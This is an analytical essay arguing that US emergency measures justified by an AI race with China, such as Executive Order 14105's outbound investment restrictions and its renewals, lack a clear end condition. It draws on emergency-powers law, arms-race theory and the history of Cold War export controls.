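# Why emergency measures justified by an AI race have no clear end

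## The argument and the ideas it depends on

An emergency measure is a power, or a suspension of ordinary rules, that a government justifies as a temporary response to a threat. The threat has usually been war. Governments at war censor newspapers, ration fuel, direct factories and detain foreigners, and they justify these measures by saying that the country is fighting. That justification no longer holds after an armistice or a surrender. Governments may still be slow to repeal wartime rules, but opponents can point to the date the fighting ended.

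American officials now defend a number of policies by pointing to a race with China to build the most capable artificial intelligence. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and made global dominance its main goal. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), collects similar language from the vice president, the secretary of defense, senators of both parties and industry lobbyists, much of it in support of lighter regulation or faster military adoption. An *AI-race measure* is any policy whose stated justification is the need to stay ahead of a rival country in AI, or not to fall behind one. Some, but not all, of these measures use formal emergency powers.

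The worry about them runs as follows:

1. An emergency measure is legitimate only while the ground for it lasts.
2. Wars end in events that everyone can recognise, and those events remove the ground for wartime measures.
3. A capability race, in which each side tries to improve what its technology can do and no one has agreed a final level, has no such event.
4. AI-race measures therefore lack a repeal trigger, an observable event that obliges or prompts someone to end them.

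No author appears to have made the whole argument. Constitutional theorists defend the premise about legitimacy. The premise about technology comes from people who study arms races and, more recently, from critics of AI policy. Lawmakers mostly take the premise about wars for granted, and hardly anyone argues for it.

### Why emergency power needs an ending

Elizabeth Goitein's *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* gives the standard modern account of why presidents are given emergency powers. Goitein directs the liberty and national security program at the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute that tracks American emergency powers. In her account, a crisis arrives without warning, existing law may not fit it, and a two-chamber legislature may be too slow to write new law in time. So the president temporarily gets more legal authority, "until the emergency passes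 or Congress has time to act".

Clinton Rossiter, an American political scientist, had set stricter terms for ending emergency power in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948). He studied how Weimar Germany, France, Britain and the United States had governed through war, rebellion and economic depression. His model was the Roman dictatorship, an office that gave one man extraordinary power for at most six months so that he could save the republic and then hand it back. Rossiter thought modern democracies would sometimes need something similar, but that a government should specify how emergency power will end before it starts to use it. The power should not outlast the crisis, and the people who hold it should never be the ones who decide when it ends.

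Rossiter's rule repairs a weakness in the argument. If a measure is legitimate as long as the reason for it lasts, and the race never ends, then a measure justified by the race stays legitimate forever, which is the opposite of what critics want to show. They also need the claim that emergency power must be temporary however long the threat lasts. Under Rossiter's rule, a government that cannot say how the crisis will end must set an end to the measure itself, for instance with a sunset clause (a provision that ends a law or power on a fixed date unless someone renews it).

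Goitein's phrase about Congress having time to act also implies a second way for any emergency to expire, which is that Congress has had time to legislate. In 2017 she said of the emergency that President George W. Bush declared after the attacks of September 11, 2001, that after sixteen years it was hard to believe Congress had lacked the time (quoted in Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). By the same reasoning, a technological rivalry that lasts a decade stops being an emergency long before the rivalry ends. This is probably the best reply to the claim that AI-race measures have no end condition at all, meaning no state of affairs in which their stated ground no longer holds. It is only a partial reply, because once a president hands the matter to Congress, Congress could enact the same measure as permanent law.

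### Wars, ratios and finish lines

American lawmakers have relied on the premise that wars have a clear end. The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets the president detain and deport people born in an enemy country, but only during a declared war or when a foreign government invades or makes a "predatory incursion". Goitein notes that before 2025, presidents had used it during the War of 1812, during the First World War and after Pearl Harbor. Those wars ended with a peace treaty, an armistice and two surrenders. Congress could tie the power to the war because it expected everyone to know when the war was over.

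The premise is easy to overstate. Insurgencies and campaigns against armed groups often fade out without a formal end, and even a formal surrender does not by itself repeal any emergency measure. But a recognisable ending publicly removes the stated reason for a measure, so an official who wants to keep it has to find another reason.

Whether a peacetime arms competition can end in a comparable way depends on what the rivals compete over. Samuel Huntington, another American political scientist, distinguished two kinds of race in his 1958 essay "Arms Races: Prerequisites and Results". In a quantitative race, each side builds more of the weapons it already has. Both sides can count the weapons, and the race can settle at a ratio that both accept or that the weaker side gives up trying to change. In a qualitative race, each side tries to replace existing weapons with better kinds, and every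 major invention starts the race again. For example, the British battleship HMS Dreadnought made older battleships obsolete in 1906, including Britain's own, so a settled ratio of older ships would have been a poor measure of naval strength.

Huntington considered quantitative arms races more dangerous than qualitative ones because they consume a growing share of each country's resources, and the strain pushes governments to end the race by agreement or by war. On this reasoning, a qualitative race is less likely to lead to war, but because its participants are under less pressure to stop, it may continue without ever reaching an agreed ratio of forces or an armistice.

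AI has features of both. Governments can count chips, data centres and power stations, at least in principle, but algorithms are harder to measure. Arbel and Tokson give an example from 2024, when much of the American lead rested on access to chips, data and capital. In September OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which spends more computation on a problem before it answers. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with the same kind of ability. Arbel and Tokson argue that o1 moved part of the contest from hardware to algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate. In Huntington's terms, a race that had looked partly quantitative became more qualitative.

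Arbel and Tokson conclude from this and similar episodes that AI competition has no finish line. The Moon race ended when a country planted its flag, but they expect AI capabilities to keep accumulating and knowledge to keep leaking to the country that is behind, through published papers, departing staff, espionage and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). In their view, a country could win a lasting victory only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's capacity for AI research or threatening annihilation until it submitted. They doubt that officials who talk of winning mean any of this, and they think those who do should say so.

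Some of the essay's own points support the objection that the race could have a winner. The essay acknowledges that leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to make the most advanced chips, have lasted for decades. It also discusses recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and its owner's advantage compounds. The essay predicts that diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity will weaken this effect, but that forecast could be wrong. If it is, one country might win the race by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals.

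Even if its lead lasts, a government that restricts something in order to stay ahead can meet that goal every day without ever finishing. The United States was ahead in stealth for decades, and the effort to preserve that lead never became pointless. So the argument about repeal can hold even if Arbel and Tokson exaggerate how fast knowledge leaks, because it requires only that there be no agreed final level.

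They also claim that each country sees the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent and responds with investment of its own, which then serves as fresh evidence that the race is real. This makes the problem worse, because a measure that speeds up one side can help create the justification for its own renewal. The mechanism is plausible and is known from other rivalries as the "security dilemma". However, they describe it in general terms and do not measure how much of either country's AI spending it explains.

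### Three ways a measure can fail to end

A measure may have no end condition at all. The aim of "dominance", for example, doesn't set one unless someone states how much dominance would be enough. A measure may also have an end condition that nobody can observe. Suppose a government promised to lift a restriction once its own military AI was safely two years ahead. No outsider could tell whether that had happened, because the rival's best systems might be in classified facilities or unreleased on a company's servers. Finally, an end condition may be clearly met without anyone acting on it.

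The American border emergency shows how that last failure can happen. In January 2025 President Trump declared a national emergency at the southern border, citing an "invasion" by migrants. Crossings then fell sharply and, as Goitein recounts, Trump said the invasion was over. Weeks later he used the same declaration to transfer hundreds of miles of federal land along the border to the Department of Defense, and in January 2026 he renewed it. A defender could answer that crossings fell because of the emergency and would rise again without it. That may be true, but the same argument could be made equally well in any year, however few crossings there were.

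Emergency measures can also continue through inertia, without anyone deciding to keep them. Julie Myers Wood, a Treasury official under George W. Bush, worked with the financial sanctions that he created by emergency order in September 2001. In the passage that Truthout reproduces, she wrote that nobody had ever decided to make them permanent. The renewals continued because letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening the question was awkward.

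The three failures need different remedies. If a measure has no end condition, a legislature has to write one or set an end date. If nobody can observe whether the condition has been met, the rivals need some means of inspection. If the measure continues because nobody acts to end it, the rule has to change so that the measure lapses unless someone acts to renew it. The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. The argument about AI races is that an end condition is missing. A measure that outlasts a clear ending, as the border emergency did, instead supports a criticism of institutions that would apply equally to wars.

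To tell the failures apart in a particular case, it helps to know the stated reason for the measure, what event would have removed that reason, whether that event happened and anyone recognised it, and who ended the measure and how long after the event.

### What governments do in the name of the race

AI-race measures also differ in what they do. An *acceleration measure* speeds up one's own side by waiving permits or suspending regulation. The AI Action Plan is an example, since it promises to remove barriers to innovation and cut "red tape". Another is the proposed ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade group, who called it "important in the race against China". The moratorium would have had an end date, but that date did not depend on the state of the race.

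A *denial measure* slows the rival. For example, Executive Order 14105 of August 2023 restricts American investment in certain advanced technologies in rival countries. The order rests on a national emergency declared over those countries' advanced technology.

*Control measures* restrict or watch people and firms at home, through secrecy rules, surveillance or compulsory orders to companies. The United States has fewer clear examples. The nearest is Trump's order of August 26, 2026, which declared an emergency over foreign threats to the electricity grid. According to National Law Review's *President Trump Reissues First-Term Executive Order Targeting Foreign-Produced Bulk Power System Equipment*, the Department of Energy may now require utilities to isolate, disconnect, replace or remove certain foreign-made equipment that was already installed. The order is only partly an AI-race measure,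 because its stated ground is grid security, and the needs of AI infrastructure, data centres and defence production are among the reasons it gives for why that security now matters more. It is still legally unsettled whether the underlying statute lets the government order the removal of equipment that an American utility owns outright.

Some classes of measure probably generate more pressure for repeal than others. Exporters and investors lose money under denial measures, so they have reason to lobby against them, and utilities that must remove equipment have even more reason. The firms most directly affected by an acceleration measure tend to gain from it. The people harmed by the suspension of a safety or environmental rule may be numerous, but each has less at stake and may not know they are affected.

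### How an American national emergency works

Most formal emergency measures in the United States fall under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Congress passed it after a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in force, according to Becky Little at History.com.

The president begins an emergency by declaring one, and the Act does not define "emergency". Goitein counts 137 provisions of federal law that a declaration makes available, on subjects from military deployment to agriculture. Nearly 100 provisions require only the declaration, according to *One Emergency After Another* by the lawyer Ben Diamond (2026). Presidents most often use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), a separate statute that lets them block transactions and freeze assets in response to a foreign threat.

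An emergency expires after one year unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and sends it to Congress. The notice can be very short. In a typical one, the president cites the original declaration, asserts that the threat persists and continues the emergency for another year. The president may renew an emergency any number of times.

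An emergency can end early if the president terminates it by order or Congress passes a joint resolution. Congress could originally end one alone, by a simple majority in each chamber, but the Supreme Court ruled such "legislative vetoes" unconstitutional in 1983, in *INS v. Chadha*. Since then, a president has been able to veto the resolution, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end Trump's earlier border emergency, but he vetoed the resolution and the override failed. The Act also requires Congress to take up each emergency every six months, which it has basically never done, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*.

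The Act does well on one of Rossiter's conditions, because every emergency includes, from the first day, a provision for ending it. It does badly on another, because the president, who holds the powers, also decides whether to renew them. Congress is the only other body that could stop him, and since 1983 he has been able to veto its attempts to do so.

### How many emergencies, and how old

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* listed 91 declarations in its June 2026 edition, of which 47 were in force according to the status of each entry. Adding four orders on cartels and drug-related tariffs that Trump renewed together with the border emergency raises the number to 51. His message to Congress, the White House's *Continuation of the national emergency with respect to the southern border*, covered emergencies "declared or expanded" in five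 orders, so one can reasonably count them as five emergencies or fewer. The ages below are based on the count of 51.

| Age in June 2026 | Number in force | Examples, with year of declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or more | 12 | Iran (1979); weapons of mass destruction (1994); the September 11 attacks (2001) |
| 10 to 19 years | 12 | North Korea (2008); criminal organisations (2011); malicious cyber activity (2015) |
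| 5 to 9 years | 10 | Foreign interference in elections (2018); communications technology (2019) |
| Under 5 years | 17 | Investment in rivals' technology (2023); energy (2025); trade deficits (2025) |

The median emergency was nearly eight years old. President Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, in response to the seizure of American hostages in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency. The list predates Trump's August 2026 order on the power grid, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026).

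The ages of these emergencies alone do not prove much about capability races. Presidents have long used IEEPA as an ordinary sanctions tool, and Congress has largely gone along with it, as Goitein observes. An emergency over Belarus or Sudan may last for decades because sanctions are useful and keeping it in force takes little paperwork.

Presidents revoked or terminated 32 of the 91 emergencies, though sometimes only to cover the same subject in a newer order. Many of the 32 named a particular government or conflict, and several ended soon after the situation changed. President Reagan declared an emergency over Nicaragua in May 1985, and President George H. W. Bush revoked it in March 1990, weeks after the Sandinista government lost an election. The emergency over Panama ended a month later, after the American invasion that removed Manuel Noriega. In these cases the president responded to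 an event that everyone could see.

By contrast, the emergencies over weapons proliferation, drug traffickers, terrorism, organised crime and hostile cyber activity all remain in force. Each concerns a kind of threat that can shrink but has no definite end, and a rival's progress in AI resembles these threats much more than it resembles the Sandinista government. The comparison is rough, since many emergencies about single countries also remain in force.

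Some emergencies also end without any outside event to explain it. Five lapsed, or seem to have lapsed, because no president renewed them. Two of these concerned standing technological and industrial dangers: foreign equipment in the power grid, and reliance on foreign adversaries for critical minerals. Trump declared both in 2020, and President Biden let them expire at the one-year limit. Neither danger had disappeared, but the new administration had other priorities. So a measure without a natural end can still end if the law makes it expire unless renewed and the official in charge is willing to let it expire. It may later be revived, however, as the grid emergency was in August 2026, in an expanded form.

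Congress has ended just one emergency on the list, the one over COVID-19, by a joint resolution in April 2023. President Biden signed it.

### A tariff emergency without its tariffs

Courts are the remaining candidate for ending an emergency, but in the tariff litigation of 2025 and 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs and the emergencies behind them continued. On April 2, 2025, Trump declared an emergency over large and persistent trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world. The Court struck the tariffs down in February 2026 because Congress had not delegated the power to impose them. Trump's order of February 20, *Ending Certain Tariff Actions* (Federal Register, 2026), stopped the collection of IEEPA duties under nine earlier orders. He gave "recent events" as the reason and did not mention the Court. Under the same order, the national emergencies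 behind the duties would "remain in effect".

Thirty-two days later Trump renewed the trade emergency for another year. The Court had removed the main power he drew from the emergency but had left the declaration in place. The renewal notice, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Trade Practices* in the Federal Register (2026), lists ten orders that had built on the original declaration and leaves out the one that ended the duties. It gives the same reason as before, that trade deficits still posed an "unusual and extraordinary threat". A lasting fall in the deficits would remove that reason, but none had occurred, and nobody has specified how large a fall would be enough.

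The declaration may not be wholly idle. Trump's February order left in place a separate rule that ends duty-free entry for low-value parcels, and the Brennan Center lists that rule among the amendments to the trade emergency. A president can also base new measures on an idle declaration without declaring another emergency. The Iraq emergency, declared in 2003, has lasted longer. In 2014 President Obama ended its substantive provisions, which protected Iraqi assets, but he kept the emergency itself, and Trump renewed it in May 2026.

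According to Diamond, judges will ask whether a statute grants the power a president claims, and that question was enough to decide the tariff case. But they often treat whether an emergency exists as a "political question" for the elected branches. Courts therefore offer the least protection where Congress wrote the fewest limits. After declaring an energy emergency in January 2025, Trump used it to waive restrictions on his authority to direct industrial investment under the Defense Production Act, a waiver that requires only that a national emergency exist. Diamond wants courts to examine such claims for bad faith. Until they do, anyone who argues in court that an AI-race emergency has outlived its reason would be raising a question that judges usually decline to hear.

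## The 2023 emergency over rival countries' advanced technology

Executive Order 14105, an investment order President Biden signed on August 9, 2023, is the closest thing the United States has to a declared emergency about an AI race. It covers three sectors: semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information technologies, and artificial intelligence. The body of the order refers only to "countries of concern", and the annex names one, China, along with Hong Kong and Macau.

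To use IEEPA, a president has to find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. In *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (Federal Register, 2023), Biden found that the threat was the "advancement by countries of concern" in technologies critical to their military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. He could have named a narrower threat, such as American money reaching Chinese weapons developers, but the order treats American investment only as something that might make the threat worse. The emergency therefore covers all of a rival's progress in these technologies, while the remedy addresses one contributor to it. This mismatch largely determines what could end the emergency.

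### What investors may not do, and what they must report

Biden told Treasury to sort investments into two tiers. It had to ban those that posed a "particularly acute" threat because they could significantly advance a rival's capabilities. Investors could make less sensitive investments but had to notify the government. Biden left Treasury to define the tiers, which it did in a rule that took effect on January 2, 2025.

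As issued, Treasury's rule restricts AI investment mainly according to what a system is for and how much computation went into training it. The rule bans investment in a Chinese company that develops AI for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or that trains any system with more than 10^25 computing operations, about half of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. The limit is 10^24 for systems trained mainly on biological data. Investors must report deals with companies that train smaller systems, down to 10^23 operations. Because these thresholds are fixed, the ban probably covers more of the Chinese industry each year as developers train larger models, even if no one amends it.

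*Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, lists the kinds of deal involved. They include buying a stake in a company, some kinds of lending, joint ventures, building a plant in China, and putting money into a foreign fund that the investor knows is likely to invest there. Publicly traded shares are exempt, as are fund stakes of up to $2 million. An American can therefore still buy shares in a listed Chinese AI company, but cannot finance a start-up that does the same banned work. Treasury drew this distinction because it wanted to stop investments likely to bring "both capital and intangible benefits", such as management advice and introductions to customers, and someone who buys a few shares brings neither.

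No official reviews each deal, so investors have to work out which tier it belongs to. If they complete a banned deal, Treasury can force them to sell the investment. They also may not knowingly direct a foreign fund to make a banned investment for them.

The emergency restricted no one for almost seventeen months. The U.S. Treasury Department asked for public comments on the day Biden signed the order, published a draft rule in June 2024 and issued the final one that October. This careful rule-making fits badly with the usual reason for emergency power, which is that Congress is too slow. Congress had also considered outbound investment before the order and failed to settle the question. According to the Congressional Research Service, members had been working on it since 2016, and in 2018 legislators weakened or dropped provisions on it after businesses objected.

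### Three renewals with one text

The president must publish a new notice each August to keep the emergency in force. Biden published the first, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries* (Federal Register, 2024), and Trump published notices under the same title in each of the next two years (Federal Register, 2025; Federal Register, 2026). All three notices have eight sentences and match almost word for word.

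| Part of the notice | August 6, 2024 (Biden) | August 6, 2025 (Trump) | August 3, 2026 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declared the emergency | "I declared" | "the President declared" | Same as 2025 |
| The threat | Advancement by countries of concern | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Why it persists | Rivals' "comprehensive, long-term strategies" | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Role of American investment | Rivals exploit it or are able to | Unchanged | Unchanged |
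| Must continue beyond | August 9, 2024 | August 9, 2025 | August 9, 2026 |
| Spelling | "cyberenabled" in one place | "cyber-enabled" throughout | Same as 2025 |

Between the first notice and the third, Treasury's rule came into force, DeepSeek released R1, and Congress put the whole investment programme into a statute. Trump mentioned none of these events in the notices. None of the notices contains the words "artificial intelligence" or "China" either, so someone who read only the 2026 notice could not tell which technologies or which country it concerned.

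The notices justify the emergency differently from the original order. In 2023, Biden found that rivals' "rapid advancement" in the three sectors significantly enhanced their ability to threaten the United States, and their long-term strategies were part of the background. In the notices, the strategies themselves significantly enhance that ability, and the sentence about rapid advancement is gone. The emergency still officially concerns advancement, but the reason for continuing it is now that rivals have a policy of pursuing it. That is easier to establish each August, since China publishes its plans for technology and seems likely to keep making them.

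Officials may have reviewed the emergency despite the identical wording. The order requires Treasury to report to the president at least once a year on how well the restrictions work and how far rivals have advanced. Treasury may recommend removing a sector or a country. But the order does not require Treasury to publish these reports, and Biden set no level of Chinese capability, high or low, at which Treasury should recommend stopping. The order implies an end only in a routine clause that lets Treasury send Congress "recurring and final reports".

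### What would make the notice false

A renewal notice is partly a claim of fact, but a stall in Chinese progress in these fields would not necessarily make it false. Although the declared threat is China's advancement, the notices justify renewal by China's strategies, and a government can keep a strategy for years without making technical progress. The wording covers any strategy that would "direct, facilitate, or otherwise support" the technologies, which could include ordinary research funding. An official could also credit the restrictions with the stall, just as a defender of the border emergency can credit it with the fall in crossings.

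The emergency would not have to end if China took the lead, even though a policy of staying ahead would have failed, because Biden did not declare the emergency over losing a lead. His description of the threat fits a China that is ahead and still improving better than a China that is behind. But the case for the investment ban would weaken. Biden worried that American investors bring prestige, contacts and managerial help, which the leading country needs less. The ban could therefore become useless even if everything in the notice remained true.

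American investment might also stop altogether, which would make it hard to defend the warning that such investment risks making the threat worse. The rest of the justification would still hold, because both presidents wrote that rivals "are exploiting or have the ability to exploit" American investment. Rivals arguably have that ability for as long as Americans have money to invest.

The 2023 emergency could have defined the threat differently. In November 2020 Trump also declared an emergency over Chinese companies, but he defined the threat as American investment in them. His renewal, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Threat From Securities* (Federal Register, 2025), concerns "securities investments that finance certain companies" in China. If Americans stopped making those investments, the stated threat would end, and financial records could confirm it. Trump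 might still renew the emergency on the theory that the investments would resume, but he would have to replace the original justification with that one.

The 2023 emergency would lose its ground if China became friendly or gave up its military aims, even if it kept advancing in AI. Britain and Japan also advance in AI, and no president has called that a threat. Biden's definition of a country of concern covers only countries with a strategy to counter American capabilities in a way that threatens national security, so a president could then take China off the annex. The notice could therefore become false. But a reconciliation between great powers usually takes years and rarely happens on a definite date, and the president, who holds the emergency powers, would decide whether it had gone far enough.

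### Congress puts the programme into law

On December 18, 2025, Trump signed the annual defence bill, which contained the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. Under the act, Treasury's authority over outbound investment does not depend on an emergency. The act also extends the programme to supercomputing and hypersonic systems, and adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the countries it covers. In *Congress Enacts Changes to Outbound Investment Security Program* (2025), the law firm Latham & Watkins calls the addition of these countries largely symbolic, because sanctions already stop most American investment there.

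Under section 8505 of the Act, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*, the whole scheme ends seven years after enactment, on December 18, 2032, regardless of the state of the race. This comes close to Rossiter's rule. Congress will have to pass another law to continue the scheme, and it may well do so. Latham & Watkins, in the same alert that notes the expiry date, read the Act as a sign that investment screening is becoming "a permanent fixture".

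Congress was no clearer than Biden about what would make the restrictions unnecessary. It justified them by saying that "countless known and unknown entities" in China and elsewhere are developing technologies with both civilian and military uses, but nobody could show that the unknown entities had stopped.

Congress wrote something like an end condition for one country, Venezuela. According to Latham & Watkins' summary, the Act covers "Venezuela under the Maduro regime". American forces seized Nicolás Maduro on January 3, 2026, sixteen days after Trump signed the Act. His vice-president then took over, so lawyers can dispute whether the regime has ended, but they know which event is in dispute. The entry for China has no such qualification.

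There has been some confusion about when the Act expires because Congress put its investment rules inside the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Most of that law expires much earlier than those rules. The same defence bill extended it only to September 30, 2026, as the Congressional Research Service records in *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding law then extended it again, according to a trade group's summary, the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. Trump signed that law on September 2, as the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) confirms. The new expiry date is apparently December 11, 2026, the date the same law sets for government funding.

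If Congress lets that date pass, the investment rules should survive. PolicyRisk's *§4564 Termination of Chapter* (2026) sets out the expiry clause, which covers subchapters I to III of the Defense Production Act, with a few exceptions. The investment rules are in a new subchapter IV. Hogan Lovells' *New outbound investment legislation in the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* instead describes them as an amendment to section 721, which deals with foreign takeovers of American companies, but Congress exempted that section from the expiry clause too.

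Treasury has until March 13, 2027, 450 days after enactment, to write new rules. The rules must require Americans to report covered deals within 30 days of completing them, according to the text on Counsel Stack. They must also set the technical limits for each technology and create a way for investors to ask in advance whether a deal is allowed. Treasury does not have to keep the ban. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *Prohibition on investments*, the Treasury secretary "may prohibit" deals in the most sensitive technologies. If the secretary chooses not to, investors would only have to report them.

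Starting in June 2027, Congress will also receive a yearly report that covers enforcement, among other things. Under the executive order, Treasury's assessments go to the president. The new report gives legislators more information as 2032 approaches, although they would not be able to judge from a record of fines and forced sales whether the restrictions are still needed.

### What the emergency still adds

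Trump renewed the emergency seven and a half months after he signed the Act. According to Goitein, an emergency is supposed to give Congress time to legislate, and Congress had already done so. There were still practical reasons to renew the emergency.

The most pressing reason to continue the emergency is that Treasury has yet to replace the old rules. It issued them under IEEPA, and they stay in force until new ones replace them. Had the emergency lapsed in August 2026, Treasury would have lost the authority under which it issued them, up to seven months before the deadline for their replacements. It could have argued that Congress had adopted the old rules, since the Act lets Treasury "issue or update existing regulations", as quoted in Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025). An investor facing a penalty would have had good reason to challenge that argument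 in court.

The emergency also allows criminal prosecution under IEEPA of anyone who breaks the current rules. The COINS Act provides for forced sales and for civil fines of up to $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Latham & Watkins consider it unclear whether criminal penalties will remain once the new rules are based on the Act.

A president might also keep the emergency because its powers could be useful later. Biden authorised Treasury to use all the powers in IEEPA to carry out his order, which leaves room for restrictions that the COINS Act does not cover. If Congress lets the Act expire in 2032, the programme may not end, because a president who has kept the emergency in force could go back to running it under IEEPA. President George W. Bush did something similar for export controls in 2001, when he declared an emergency because the export statute had expired,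 and Trump renewed that emergency in *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (Federal Register, 2025).

A pending House bill could make standing emergencies even more useful to presidents. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, describes the bill, which would let presidents make companies put government contracts first only in response to a natural disaster, a public health emergency or a declared national emergency. A president who had kept open an emergency over AI and semiconductors might already meet that condition for an order to chipmakers.

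The need to protect the old rules should disappear once Treasury issues new ones, so the renewal due in August 2027 will be a better test than the last one. If the new rules are in force by then and the president still signs the same eight sentences, the renewal's main purpose will be to hold powers in reserve.

### The government's case for lasting powers

Biden described the rivals' strategies as "comprehensive" and "long-term" in the first sentence of his findings, and he never claimed that the threat would pass quickly. In *President Biden Signs Executive Order on Addressing United States Investments* (2023), the White House described the order as a way to protect technologies "critical to the next generation of military innovation". A contest over future weapons could easily last a generation, and on this view a government should keep its defences for as long as the danger lasts.

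The consequences of a mistake also favour keeping the restrictions. Some investors lose money and some Chinese start-ups find other backers if Treasury keeps them a year too long, but lifting them a year too early may let American expertise reach a military laboratory, which no later order can undo, so an official who weighs the two errors will renew the restrictions. Defenders can add that the programme is narrow, that Treasury consulted the public on it, and that Congress has since endorsed it by statute.

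I think this is a good defence of the investment restrictions and a poor one of the emergency.

A legislature can plan for a danger that officials expect to last for decades, and Congress has now done so. The argument from serious mistakes would also be just as strong in 2035 or 2050, so it gives no basis for deciding when the emergency should end. The official aim has no clear end point either. When Treasury issued its rule, the government described the purpose as preventing China "from advancing in key technologies" (American Presidency Project, 2024).

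Business groups object more narrowly that foreign firms may take whatever share of the Chinese market American ones give up. If they do, the restrictions cost American companies money without slowing China much. The Trump administration reviewed the order in 2025, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the review examined whether it included "sufficient controls". Officials who are asking whether to tighten a programme are unlikely to conclude that it has served its purpose.

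### Three other measures

Trump declared an earlier emergency, over communications technology, in May 2019 and renewed it most recently in May 2026. His stated reason was that foreign adversaries exploit weaknesses in the equipment, software and services that handle American data. The order does not mention AI and sets no end point. But the Commerce Department's 2021 rule for carrying it out lists technology integral to AI among the products that officials may review and block. Officials can therefore use the emergency against Chinese AI products, even though competition in AI was not a reason for declaring it.

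The energy emergency that Trump declared in January 2025 comes closer to an AI-race justification. He blamed inadequate energy supply and an unreliable grid, and warned that demand from "the next generation of technology" would make both worse. He added that the country needed reliable energy to stay at the forefront of innovation, which is a technology-race argument, although he did not name AI. He renewed the emergency in January 2026. The order sets no level of supply that would be enough, even though officials already measure electricity reserves, fuel output and prices. American oil production was at a record high when he declared the emergency, so opponents could dispute its basis from the start.

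The same reasoning has kept old power plants open. In May 2025 the Department of Energy ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to keep running, days before its owner planned to close it, and has renewed the order repeatedly since. The department acted under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which has its own definition of an emergency and limits such orders to 90 days at a time. A month before the first order, Trump had told the department to speed up its use of that section, and had attributed the surge in electricity demand partly to AI data centres. Engineers can check whether Michigan is short of power, but growth in demand from data centres could support a new 90-day order for as long as companies keep building them.

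Trump described the AI race most openly in a December 2025 order that uses no emergency power. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told other agencies to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that have them. His reason was that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that American companies must be free to innovate to win it. The order's stated policy is to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, which implies that the country is already ahead, though the order also says it still has to win.

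The AI Action Plan of July 2025 comes closer to defining winning. It predicts that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. One could try to measure an ecosystem's size by counting users, chips or companies. But the plan does not say how large a lead would be enough, or which policies the government would drop after reaching it.

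The December order does point to an event that could end it. Trump presented the action against state laws as necessary "until such a national standard exists", meaning a federal AI law that overrides them. The passage of such a law would be easy to notice, but it would not mean that the race was over, and it would probably make the limits on state regulation permanent. The order also does not lapse when Congress acts. It uses no emergency power, so no president has to renew it each year, and it stays in force until a president revokes it, a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

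## Export controls that continued after the Soviet Union collapsed

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. Its end was unmistakable, though no treaty or surrender marked it, and it removed the main adversary against whom the United States and its allies had restricted exports for more than forty years. Twenty-seven months later, the allies closed the committee that ran their joint restrictions. The United States kept its own rules in force and, since 2022, has used them to keep advanced AI chips out of China.

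### The committee and its successor

Western governments set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from communist countries, including China. By the end it had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (Grimmett, 2006) describes how it worked. Officials met in Paris to agree on three lists of restricted items, one each for munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods. No treaty bound the members, and each applied the lists through its own laws. But decisions needed consensus, so any member could veto another's sale. The United States was most likely to object, while France, Britain and West Germany often seemed more interested in exporting.

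The members gave up that veto when they closed CoCom. They agreed to close it on November 16, 1993 because, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's official history, its "East-West focus was no longer the appropriate basis for export controls". CoCom closed on March 31, 1994, and from then on each country decided for itself what to export.

When their joint export control system ended, the Western allies each agreed to keep using its lists in their national controls until a successor was ready. In December 1995, 28 governments agreed to form that successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its lists took effect on November 1, 1996, so the allies went 31 months without a joint system in operation but still had a common set of lists.

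Wassenaar is much looser than CoCom. Its members agree on lists of weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and they tell each other about certain sales and refusals. No member can block another's sale. If one member refuses to sell something to a buyer, another may still sell it soon afterward, but must report the sale within 60 days if the goods are sensitive. The United States proposed a ban on such sales in 1999, but Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked it.

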